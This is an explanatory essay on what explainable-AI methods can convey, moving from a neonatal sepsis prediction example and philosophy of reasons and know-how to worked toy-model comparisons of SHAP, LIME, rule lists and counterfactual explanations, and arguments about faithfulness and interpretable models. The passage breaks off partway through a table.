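# What explanations of AI decisions can and cannot convey about the basis of judgement

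## What would it mean to explain the basis of a judgement?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the demand for it comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure works out a function from past examples and nobody writes down the rules for refusing a loan or flagging a scan. An explanation of such a decision may be a list of weighted factors, a set of rules, a statement of what would have changed the result, or a paragraph of reasons. All of these consist of statements. Skilled people, however, often act on more than they can state, so the limits of explanation concern human judgement as much as machines. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about what the unstated part consists of.

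In an invented case, a nurse with twenty years on a neonatal ward stops at the cot of a two-day-old boy and orders urgent tests for infection. When a doctor asks why, she says he looks wrong. She has not seen his morning blood results. A few minutes later, the ward's prediction software, which has those results, flags the boy as at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It lists three factors: a high level of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), a low platelet count, and birth at 33 weeks.

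Both halves of this example are plausible. Badran, Al-Smadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Culture-Confirmed Neonatal Sepsis*, built such a model from the records of 3,274 newborns at a Jordanian hospital, and they highlight the same three measures in their abstract. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of adult wards and found that nurses' worry can arise with or without a change in the patient's vital signs. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, another review, found eleven papers in which senior nurses described sensing trouble in this way. Much of this evidence is nurses' own testimony, and people may best remember the hunches that came true.

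The list gives the doctor three facts that she can check, but it doesn't show how they combined into a warning. She learns from the nurse that somebody who has seen a great many newborns is worried, and that she should look at the child and not only at the chart, but she doesn't learn what about him caused the worry.

The nurse and the software each made a judgement, meaning a verdict on a particular case that no rule settles by itself. The software's threshold determines when it raises an alarm, but no medical rule determines whether this boy is infected. It is harder to say what each judgement rests on, because "basis" can mean at least three things.

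### Causes, reasons and competence

The basis of a judgement can mean whatever actually caused the verdict. For the nurse, the causes might include the boy's colour, the way he lay, his mother's anxious face, and a baby who nearly died on the ward last month. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* behind late hospital admission of seriously ill children reports that parental concern was among the most likely triggers of a clinician's gut feeling. For the software, the causes are the recorded values, the arithmetic the model performs on them and, further back, the training data. The causes of the verdict are not the same as the causes of the illness. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns, of its own results, that a feature's contribution to a model's output does not establish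 that the feature causes sepsis.

"Basis" can also mean the reasons that support the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Most philosophers take such reasons to be facts, and on a common view they hold whether or not anyone has noticed them. The boy's C-reactive protein is a reason to test him. It supports the nurse's order as much as the alarm, but it played no part in her decision because she had not seen it.

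Conversely, a model's computation can include a factor that gives no one on the ward a reason for a decision. Badran and colleagues list whether the baby was exclusively breastfed at discharge among the variables their model uses. They say this is not a valid predictor for real-time use; nobody can know it when the decision about testing has to be made.

People can report their reasons honestly even when none of those reasons is good. The encyclopedia gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing. From his point of view, her infidelity motivates him, but it never happened, and nothing justifies what he does.

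Philosophers of knowledge use "based on" more narrowly, to relate a belief to the reason for which someone holds it. On most accounts, the reason must cause the belief, but causing it is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats a case from Alvin Plantinga in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause that belief but is not evidence for it.

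A harder case is the superstitious lawyer. He believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading, then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The argument alone could not have overcome his wish to believe that the culprit had been caught. Keith Lehrer, who devised the case, thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. The same question arises for any system that produces an output by one process and a sound rationale for it by another.

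Finally, the basis of a judgement can be the competence exercised in reaching it. In 3:16 AM's *the virtue epistemologist*, Ernest Sosa calls an attempt "apt" if and only if its success manifests the agent's competence, and he applies this to medicine and law as well as archery. A lucky guess that the boy is ill would be correct but not apt. Competence is a matter of know-how, which is being able to do something, rather than know-that, which is knowing that something is the case. Know-that has propositional form, meaning that its content is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the platelet count is low". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the modern dispute over whether know-how is a kind of know-that began with Gilbert Ryle, who denied that it is.

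A record of results can give an observer good evidence of competence, even if the observer knows almost nothing about the causes of a judgement or the reasons for it. The record for gut feeling is mixed. In one of the two studies covered by the review of seriously ill children, gut feeling did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection. In the other, acting on it could have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm involves.

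Badran and colleagues report that their model caught 98% of infections in the test data. That is impressive, but the counts need some care, because they give 97 infected infants in the test set and their stated sampling method should have put about 154 there. They also ask for testing at other hospitals before anyone uses the model at the bedside. In any case, neither record includes the reason this boy raised an alarm, and a student who memorised the three factors would not have gained the nurse's ability to spot an infection.

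The three senses can be connected. On John Turri's theory of basing, a person believes something for a reason when that reason causes the belief in a way that manifests the person's cognitive traits, meaning settled dispositions to form beliefs in certain ways. The theory connects causes, reasons and something close to competence within the person who judges, but an account given to someone else can still convey one of them and leave out the others.

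### Explanation and justification

Here, an explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did, and a justification is an account of why it was right or permissible, given the facts and the norms that apply. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that AI research has not converged on a definition of either term, and the definitions in use differ in substance. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, for whom an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision and a justification adds why the decision is right and just. On that view, every justification includes an explanation. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, allows for a justification that shows why a decision is good without describing how anyone reached it.

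Miller's usage fits the ward example better. Suppose that an hour later the nurse writes in the notes that the boy was premature, that his C-reactive protein was high, and that hospital guidelines call for tests in such cases. All of this is true and the order for tests was right, but the note doesn't explain why she stopped at the cot.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) thinks that people affected by a decision mostly need its justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how one can defend it). He points out that nobody expects a judge's neuron firing patterns along with the ruling, yet explainable AI often offers something similar. Someone refused a loan should instead get the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract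 terms, and an argument that connects them.

This seems right about what a borrower can use, but a bank could write a good argument of this sort for a refusal that had a different cause. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that rational-seeming grounds can discourage people from contesting a decision that has no real justification, and that an explanation may cite an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that is a proxy for a legally protected one. To detect this, someone has to know what caused the decision.

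### Why a readable model can still be opaque

Being able to inspect software does not always reveal why it produces a given output. A trained neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and Carlos Zednik observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers typically have access to their values. People still call such a model opaque, or a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that they mean they can see the inputs and outputs but not why the one leads to the other, and that a main reason is complexity beyond human comprehension.

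The sepsis model is small, but it consists of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the platelet count falls below a certain value. A nurse could read any one of these. Badran and colleagues list how often the model uses each variable in a check, and the figures add up to about 5,800. The three measures in the abstract account for just under a third of them, though this is a crude guide to importance because a frequent check may make little difference. Someone could read all 5,800 checks in a day or two and still have very little sense of what the model treats as a sick baby.

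Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, the complexity of products with many layers, and the inscrutability of learned models. These models may weigh billions of relations among variables, and their outputs can jump and reverse unexpectedly. Publishing the parameters addresses the secrecy but not the complexity or the inscrutability.

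Opacity also depends on the person. Zednik starts from Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque to someone who does not know its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts that bear on what that person needs to understand. An engineer looking for a fault might need to know parameter values, but the boy's parents need a different kind of fact, so more parameter values would not help them.

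There is some disagreement about whether the training process is also opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that only the finished network is opaque, because the training procedure is explicit and students in a first course often have to program parts of it themselves. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns. Slightly different starting values can send training down a different path, each adjustment affects the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the data. They add that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a system without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. The two positions are compatible, since someone can know every step of the training procedure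 without understanding how the network learns from it.

### What people want when they ask why

People who ask for an explanation rarely want a complete causal history. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Miller's survey, describe everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. "Why did you order tests?" could mean "why now, and not at the evening round?" or "why him, and not the girl in the next cot?", and a good answer to one may not answer the other. Some philosophers doubt that all explanation is fundamentally contrastive, but Miller found a good deal of experimental evidence that people prefer explanations of this kind.

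Explanations are selective because the speaker picks one or two of many causes, based on what the listener already knows and cares about. For example, Badran and colleagues' abstract lists gestational age among three important predictors, although it comes sixth in their table, behind haemoglobin and two measures of white blood cells. That may be sensible, since prematurity means a lot to a neonatologist. But a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether the predictors were chosen for their relevance to the reader or their weight in the model.

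Explanations are also social, in that the listener can ask another question. If the doctor asks "wrong how?", the nurse may say that the patient is greyer than yesterday and did not protest when she moved him. A fixed list of factors doesn't allow such follow-up, but engineers could build systems that do, and Mittelstadt and colleagues urge them to.

How good an explanation is depends on its audience. Lazar defines explaining something as communicating information that enables some audience to reach a justified understanding of it, and a mere feeling of understanding does not count. Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what the audience wants to do.

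An audience may want to hold somebody responsible. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The nurse is accountable to her hospital in this sense, but the software is not, so some person or organisation has to answer for its alarms.

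This leaves two questions. The first is how much of the basis of a judgement, in any of its three senses, anybody can put into words. The evidence is mixed. Douw and colleagues reduced 170 descriptions of nurses' worry to 37 signs under ten headings, which suggests that nurses can describe quite a lot of what they mean by "looks wrong", but one of the headings is "knowing without a rationale". Sorting day-old chicks by sex is a standard example of a skill people can't put into words, and sorters learn it on live birds. Yet in a 1987 experiment by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, summarised in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), about a minute's instruction on a single visual cue raised novices' accuracy from 60.5% to 84% on 18 difficult photographs.

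The other question is how much somebody must state to be answerable for a judgement. There is no obvious reason why the answer should be "as much as can be stated". A hospital might reasonably accept "he looks wrong" from a nurse whose past alarms it has checked, but demand much more before skipping a child's tests on the basis of an equally brief statement or three factors on a screen.

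## What do feature attributions, rule lists and counterfactuals state?

The three factors behind the sepsis alarm are easy to read, but what would make such a list true or false depends on the method that produced it. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, and SHAP and LIME are two of the most popular ways to compute one. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules that yields a decision. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. If the model is small enough, anyone can write out what each of these means in an ordinary sentence and check it against every possible case.

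Imagine a bank that records two facts about each loan applicant. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if the applicant's account is older than two years and 0 if not. The bank approves anyone who scores 55 or more, and it is considering two models:

f = 20 + 30x1 + 10x2 + 20x1x2

g = 20 + 40x1 + 20x2

The last term of f is an interaction, because it adds 20 points only when an applicant has both features. Model g has no such term.

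| Applicant | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (0,0) | 20, refuse | 20, refuse |
| Older account only (0,1) | 30, refuse | 40, refuse |
| Steady income only (1,0) | 50, refuse | 60, approve |
| Both (1,1) | 80, approve | 80, approve |

The models disagree about only one kind of person, someone with a steady income and a new account.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the participants and its score as the proceeds.

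Most models need a value for every input, so an attribution method can't simply leave one out. Instead, it usually starts from a baseline, a reference case whose values stand in for the applicant's. It then switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the score changes each time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order of switching.

This example compares an applicant who has both features with a baseline person who has neither. Under f, switching income first raises the score from 20 to 50, a gain of 30. Switching it after the account raises the score from 30 to 80, a gain of 50. Income's average gain is therefore 40. The account adds 10 points if it is switched first and 30 if it is switched second, so its average is 20. Under g, income adds 40 and the account adds 20 in either order. SHAP therefore assigns 40 to income and 20 to the account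 for both models.

For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when i is added to S, and the left-hand bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

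The attribution means that this applicant scored 60 points more than someone with neither feature, and that, averaged over the two orders of adding the features, her income added 40 points and her older account added 20. This is true of both models. But without the older account, f would refuse her and g would approve her, and she can't tell from the attribution which decision she would get.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) explains that SHAP splits every interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it. The 20 interaction points in f therefore become 10 for income and 10 for the account, and the resulting totals, 30 + 10 = 40 and 10 + 10 = 20, happen to match the weights in g. An explanation could distinguish the models by listing the interaction separately, as 30, 10 and 20 for f and 40, 20 and 0 for g. However, n inputs have 2ⁿ such terms, counting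 the constant, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Many of these may be close to zero, and the paper describes a search for the few that account for most of the variation in a model's scores, though the search will not always find a short list.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley's division is the only one of this additive kind that meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline score must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give this result little weight because the proof applies only once v(S) has been defined, and the many ways to define it give very different results.

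The choice of baseline alone can change the attributions. If the same successful applicant is compared with someone who has a steady income and a new account, her income gets 0 and her account gets 30 under f, while under g they get 0 and 20, so this baseline does separate the models. Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for such choices. A refused applicant may want to hear only about things she can change, such as a missing diploma, and the bank can keep her age off the list by giving the baseline the same age. This seems sensible, but a bank could also use it to leave out a factor that it would rather not discuss.

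Many users average over a large number of baselines instead, so they must choose where the stand-in values come from. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common methods: draw them at random from the data, draw them from cases that match the applicant on the inputs already switched, or follow a causal model of how the inputs affect each other. If each row of the table covers a quarter of the bank's customers, random draws give 22.5 and 12.5 under f, and 20 and 10 under g.

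Matching can also give points to an input that the model never uses. Suppose the bank records whether applicants are paid by direct deposit, and exactly those with a steady income are. Neither model uses this record. But because direct deposit lets one infer a steady income, matching gives it 10 points under g, the same as income, although changing it alone would never alter a score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has a similar example. Sundararajan and Najmi found the effect in a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet all seven received non-zero shares. They warn that someone who checks a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a forbidden input. The 10 points correctly describe what one could predict from knowing about the direct deposit, but they are as much about the bank's customers as about the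 model.

A share of zero is ambiguous too. If the baseline is the average person, someone of average height gets zero for height, however heavily the model relies on height.

### LIME

The other popular attribution method fits a simple model to a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to make altered copies of the case in question, obtain the model's output for each copy, and fit a weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model h that minimises

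Σ π(z) [ f(z) − h(z) ]² + Ω(h)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its closeness to the original, and Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity, which in the paper's experiments caps the number of inputs in the sum.

With only four possible applicants, the fit is easy to do by hand. For the applicant with both features, her own case gets a weight of 1, the two cases that differ in one feature get 1/4 each, and the case that differs in both gets 1/16. The best fit to f is then 7.2 + 46x1 + 26x2. It is off by less than a point for her, by 3.2 points for each applicant with one feature, and by 12.8 points for the applicant with neither. The fit means that, of all weighted sums of these two inputs, the one with 46 points for income and 26 for the account comes closest to the model's scores for this applicant and people like her.

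For g, the fit is exact and gives 40 and 20 with any weights. LIME therefore distinguishes the two models, which SHAP did not do with the (0,0) baseline. But this depends on how quickly the weights fall off with distance. If all four cases count equally, the fit to f becomes 15 + 40x1 + 20x2, and the two models again have the same attributions. That fit also gives the person with a steady income and a new account 55 points, enough for approval, when her real score is 50. If the weights concentrate on the applicant's own case, the attributions approach 50 and 30, the points the applicant would lose without each feature. Each fit is correct for its chosen neighbourhood. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's usual settings as heuristic, and show that one particular set of weights gives the Shapley values.

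A reader who sees only "46 and 26" also can't tell that f has an interaction, since a model that just added 46 and 26 would give the same list. The size of the misfit would be a clue, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of it. When there are more than a handful of inputs, LIME can only use a sample of the altered copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

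Attributions can still reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that its prediction for one post depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A rough list of words, without exact weights, was enough to reveal the problem because readers already know that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

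### Rule lists

An attribution is about one case, whereas a rule list covers all of them. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20; otherwise, "yes" for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise, "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences; and otherwise "no".

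Their method, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

R = ℓ + λK

where ℓ is the fraction of the training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces errors by more than 1% of the cases. CORELS also produces a proof that no other list built from the available conditions does better on the training data.

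The rule lists for the bank's models follow from the table. The list for f is "if the applicant has a steady income and an older account, approve; otherwise refuse". The list for g is "if the applicant has a steady income, approve; otherwise refuse". Written as propositions, these are "f approves everyone who has both features and nobody else" and "g approves everyone who has a steady income and nobody else". Both are exactly true, and they make it clear that only g approves applicants who have a steady income but no older account.

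The rule list for g omits the score, so a successful applicant can't tell whether she passed by 25 points or by 5. It also omits the account, although the account is worth 20 points.

These lists are exact because the example is tiny. Suppose the bank adopts f but also approves anyone with a guarantor, and that six of its last 1,000 decisions were approvals for this reason alone. If CORELS learns from those decisions with λ at 0.01, the list with a single rule scores 0.006 + 0.01 = 0.016, where lower is better. Adding a rule for guarantors removes the errors but raises the score to 0.02, so CORELS returns the shorter list, which is wrong about six people. With 30 such approvals, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.02, and CORELS would include the guarantor rule. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a fraction λ of the training cases. The list therefore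 omits unusual circumstances first, and people in those circumstances may well be the ones who most want an explanation.

This matters much less when the rule list itself makes the decisions, as lists produced by CORELS are meant to. The list then fully describes how the system decides, and its mistakes are wrong predictions about the world. Angelino and colleagues report that such lists predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool, on data from a Florida county.

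Even a complete rule list can mislead someone who sees only the rule that applied to him. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences gets a "yes" from the rule about young men. If he had been a woman, or 40 years old, he would still have got a "yes", from the rule about prior offences. The rule he sees used his age and sex, but changing either would not have changed the prediction.

### Counterfactual explanations

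A counterfactual explanation describes differences of that kind. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) opens its proposal with an example in which someone with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank refused her a loan but would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She can use this information without understanding anything about how the model works.

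To find such a statement, a program starts from the applicant's inputs x and searches for the nearest inputs x′ that give the result she wanted. It minimises

c [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs, and c is a weight that the program raises until the output is close enough to y′.

Model f gives the applicant with a steady income and a new account 50 points and refuses her. Only one change would have got her approved, so the counterfactual explanation is, "Model f refused this applicant, and if her account had been older than two years and every other recorded input had stayed the same, f would have approved her." This is true, because she would have scored 80, and it is probably more useful to her than any list of weights. It omits that an older account would not have helped her without the steady income.

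Thomson, van Stein and colleagues argue in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all deal badly with interactions. In the bank's case, this is a little harsh on counterfactuals, which expose the interaction for some applicants but not others. For an applicant with neither feature, the nearest approval requires both under f but only a steady income under g. An applicant who has only the older account would be told under either model that she needs a steady income.

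Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. If the bank accepts guarantors, the applicant with the new account could have got her loan with an older account or with a guarantor. The distance measure determines which one the program reports, and Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that the smallest change has a sensible general definition. The nearest counterfactual may not be the one that would help an applicant contest the decision.

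In an experiment by Wachter and colleagues, changing the distance measure greatly changed the counterfactual. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the network predicted above-average grades. They searched for a nearby student with an average prediction. Using plain squared distance, they got a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. After adjusting the distance for how much each input varies, they got a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. They recommend a measure that adds up the changes, each divided by the typical spread of that input, partly because the resulting counterfactuals tend to change only a few inputs and so are shorter to state.

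In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the search also changed race to white for the Black students, which is evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

### Why a factor should count, and what the bank never recorded

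Suppose that, instead of the age of the applicant's account, x2 recorded whether she lives north of the river. Every attribution, rule and counterfactual given so far would still be true with the label changed. None of them includes a reason why the factor should count for or against a loan. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that their rule lists are not causal models and should not guide policy.

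The gap is much older than machine learning. Wachter and colleagues cite a textbook example of an early rule-based system that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. The explanation leaves out how high inflation has to be and why these conditions justify a tax cut, because the people who wrote the rules had supposedly settled these points already. A bank that trains a model on past loans may never have settled them. Huang and Grote think that justifying a model includes addressing whether it uses legitimate considerations. In their view, its developers and the institutions that use it owe an answer for the model as a whole, separately from any explanation of a single decision.

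Every form also depends on how somebody chose to describe the applicants. Suppose the bank replaces "steady income" with two inputs, "has a job" and "has kept it for a year", and treats an income as steady when both are true. Every applicant's score stays the same, but the interaction in f now involves three inputs, so the account's Shapley value against a baseline of all zeros falls from 20 to about 16.7. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a more drastic case, in which a model classifies photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned. An explanation built out of patches of the image cannot express that reason, since the tone is not in any particular patch.

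Some relevant facts are not in the inputs in any form. The applicant with the new account may have moved to this bank last year after 15 years as a reliable customer of another one, but her input to the model is still (1,0). SHAP could attribute her score to her income and her account, a rule could cite the missing older account, and a counterfactual could show what the result would have been with an older account. All three explanations could be accurate without mentioning her 15 years at the other bank.

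Huang and Grote describe a medical case of the same kind. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. This is generally reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model has no input for thalassaemia, no explanation of its output can include the condition. Yaojun could raise it himself, but he would first have to work out that the prediction about his diet makes sense only because of iron, which is also missing from the counterfactual.

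## Are these explanations true of the system they explain?

The bank example was small enough that anyone could check an explanation against every possible applicant. Nobody can do that with a real model, and the explanation usually comes from a separate procedure that approximates the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without correctly describing how it produces them. At the imaginary bank, the customers who have direct deposit are exactly those with a steady income. The rule "approve anyone who has direct deposit and an older account" reproduces every decision model f makes about current customers, even though f never uses the direct deposit record. The rule would fail as soon as someone without a steady income set up direct deposit.

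Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that journalists at ProPublica made a mistake of this kind about COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. They fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simple model can use race to mimic predictions that COMPAS may have made without it. Rudin doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, and it is hard for outsiders to find out because the tool is secret.

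Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two stricter conditions for a faithful attribution. First, it must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes an input or an internal variable. Second, the changes must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. The direct deposit rule fails the first condition. They argue that SHAP often fails the second, because swapping in baseline values can create cases unlike any in the training data, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The model's output for such a case is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

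### Why a simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's best-known argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it may have no way to tell whether it is right in her case.

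Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version, the complexity gap theorem. Here an explanation is a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to interpret. K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The theorem is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short. Suppose that g gave the same output as f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

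This follows almost directly from the definition of K, so it shows less than it may seem to. A single wrong input is enough to satisfy it, and that input might describe an applicant who will never exist. K also measures the complexity of what a model does, not the size of its file, so a network with a billion parameters that had only learned to check for a steady income would have a tiny K. The gap also depends on which output needs explaining. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income and an older account" is shorter than f's scoring formula but never wrong about f's approvals, because the approvals are a simpler function than the scores.

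It would be more useful to know how often a simple explanation must be wrong. Rao states that, for a yes-or-no function picked at random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right, because a program slightly shorter than the table could list nearly all the outputs. The proof's counting argument does hold for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. But trained models are not random functions. A model that predicts anything well has learned some pattern, and a short description may capture much of it.

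Both arguments also depend on treating an explanation as a stand-in for the whole model. But the counterfactual "if her account had been older than two years, f would have approved her" is exactly true, because it covers only a single change for a single applicant. Rudin separately criticizes explanations that cover so little, using the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both may accurately show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but neither helps anyone understand how it uses them.

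### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation. One kind is the rule list. Another is the additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The curve for age, for example, can show predicted risk falling and then levelling off. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. She matched COMPAS with three rules, and she points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, almost three-quarters of the forms will have at least one error.

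In a later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models do so well. The "Rashomon effect" is the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. Noise makes this more likely. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that nobody could have foreseen, and beyond a certain point a more complex model only fits chance patterns in the training data. Rudin grants that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where there is much less noise because the correct label for a photograph of a chair, for example, doesn't depend on unforeseeable events.

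Results from 2026 mostly support her view on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, had the best average rank, just ahead of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the same kind of model scored 0.843 and the best alternative scored 0.844. It took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the alternative took 19 minutes.

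However, a readable model may consist of three rules or dozens of curves, and the curves are much harder to take in. But the two more compact models in the 40-dataset comparison trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on a standard measure, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a developer may have to try several to find a good one.

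Some of the strongest models for tabular data are now large, opaque pretrained networks. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, and performance on 55 datasets stayed about the same. A bank could then list the past customers whose outcomes carried the most weight in a refusal. But the earlier layers, which nobody can interpret, still determine which customers count as similar.

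Madsen and colleagues have tried something comparable with language. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output, so that the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because of that difference in training, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from making the model readable, though their experiments at other sizes suggest that readability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Even the labels can mislead, because a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The attribution would then correctly predict the effect of changing that variable, but the reader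 would still misunderstand what the variable represents.

### What an attribution leaves open

A user of an opaque model may have only the attributions to rely on. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these can be useless for some of the questions people most want to ask. For example, a simpler bank might score applicants on income alone and approve anyone with 55 points or more, with scores changing linearly between the values in the table.

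| Annual income | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the rising model | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Score under the falling model | 60 | 50 | 20 |

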